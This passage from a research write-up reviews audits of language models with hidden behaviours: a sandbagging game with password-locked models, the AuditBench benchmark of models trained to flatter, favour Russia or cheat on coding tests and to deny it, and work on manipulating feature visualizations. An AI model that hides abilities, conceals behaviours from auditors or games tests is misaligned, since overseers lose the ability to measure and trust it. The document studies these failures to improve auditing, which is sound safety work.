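In 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a harder auditing game about sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged (Cedar and Oak) and three that were honest, and a second team of auditors had to tell them apart. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given its password, and the password could not contain any information about how to solve the task.

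In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models or use gradients, which ruled out methods such as GCG and EPO. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90 percent confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release.

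False credit was a large part of the problem. The auditors had expected irrelevant prompts to help only a model that was hiding something, but these prompts often helped the honest models as much or more. The auditors also found one honest model's mistakes suspicious because they expected more from a model of its size. That model was an exact copy of the small reference model, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked bigger.

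In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct solution brought out Cedar's full ability, and they identified it. They now had two of the five right. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later test showed it would have worked there too.

The size of the improvement was still a misleading measure of hidden ability. Oak improved by about 35 percentage points after training but by only 13 when given its password, so by the password measure, more than half of the gain wasn't hidden ability. An honest model also improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

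Nobody tried a gradient-based search for inputs, even in the second phase. Such a search might have found an input other than the password that unlocks Cedar, since training on one example was enough to unlock it. It probably would not have found the password itself, given how badly EPO and GCG did on passwords of more than one token.

#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to compare many tools under the same conditions. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

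| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with openings from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
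| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools in the *AuditBench* comparison used a second language model to write many varied inputs. In feature visualization terms, these inputs were under a very strong naturalness prior. None of the tools used gradients to search for inputs, so *AuditBench* can't show whether a gradient search would have done better or worse.

The behaviours are also easy to reveal with natural inputs. Many appear in ordinary conversation, and those with a trigger have a meaningful one. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. When the investigator had it write the user's turn, it produced users who said they worked there, which revealed the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. A meaningless password would not have appeared this way unless the model had learned to write it. The benchmark also tests models' tendencies rather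 than their capabilities.

Tools that read the model's activations helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs without a tool, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an "activation oracle", which describes activations in words. Two of the tools that use a helper model did slightly better, with 15 each.

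No tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing.

False credit appeared here too. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false leads. Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones hides some of the harm from those leads. In the sandbagging game, the same problem led the auditors to accuse every honest model.

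Even good evidence didn't always lead to the right conclusion. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder correctly surfaced features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An investigator could likewise fail to make use of a readable optimized prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the technique behind it, though they add that this may change as agents become more capable.

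### Auditors who did not train the model

Someone who can modify a network can make its feature visualizations mislead an auditor while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization is unreliable for audits by a third party, such as a regulator, that did not train the model. They don't know whether a company would do this. But a company with something to hide would have a motive, and the network's accuracy would look normal to the auditor.

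For ordinary networks, they advise using visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence, such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination may not be reliable, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate dataset examples too.

This warning applies most directly to an auditor who infers what a unit does from a visualization. An auditor can also use an optimized input to demonstrate that a model has a capability. If a prompt makes a model solve hacking challenges that weren't used to find the prompt, and control models don't improve with it, then the model has the ability when given that prompt. This is true even if the prompt isn't fluent and nobody can interpret it.

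A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. The model may lack the ability, the prior may have excluded the right input, or the search may have got stuck. EPO and GCG both missed the password "blooming flower", even though it is a natural phrase of only two tokens.
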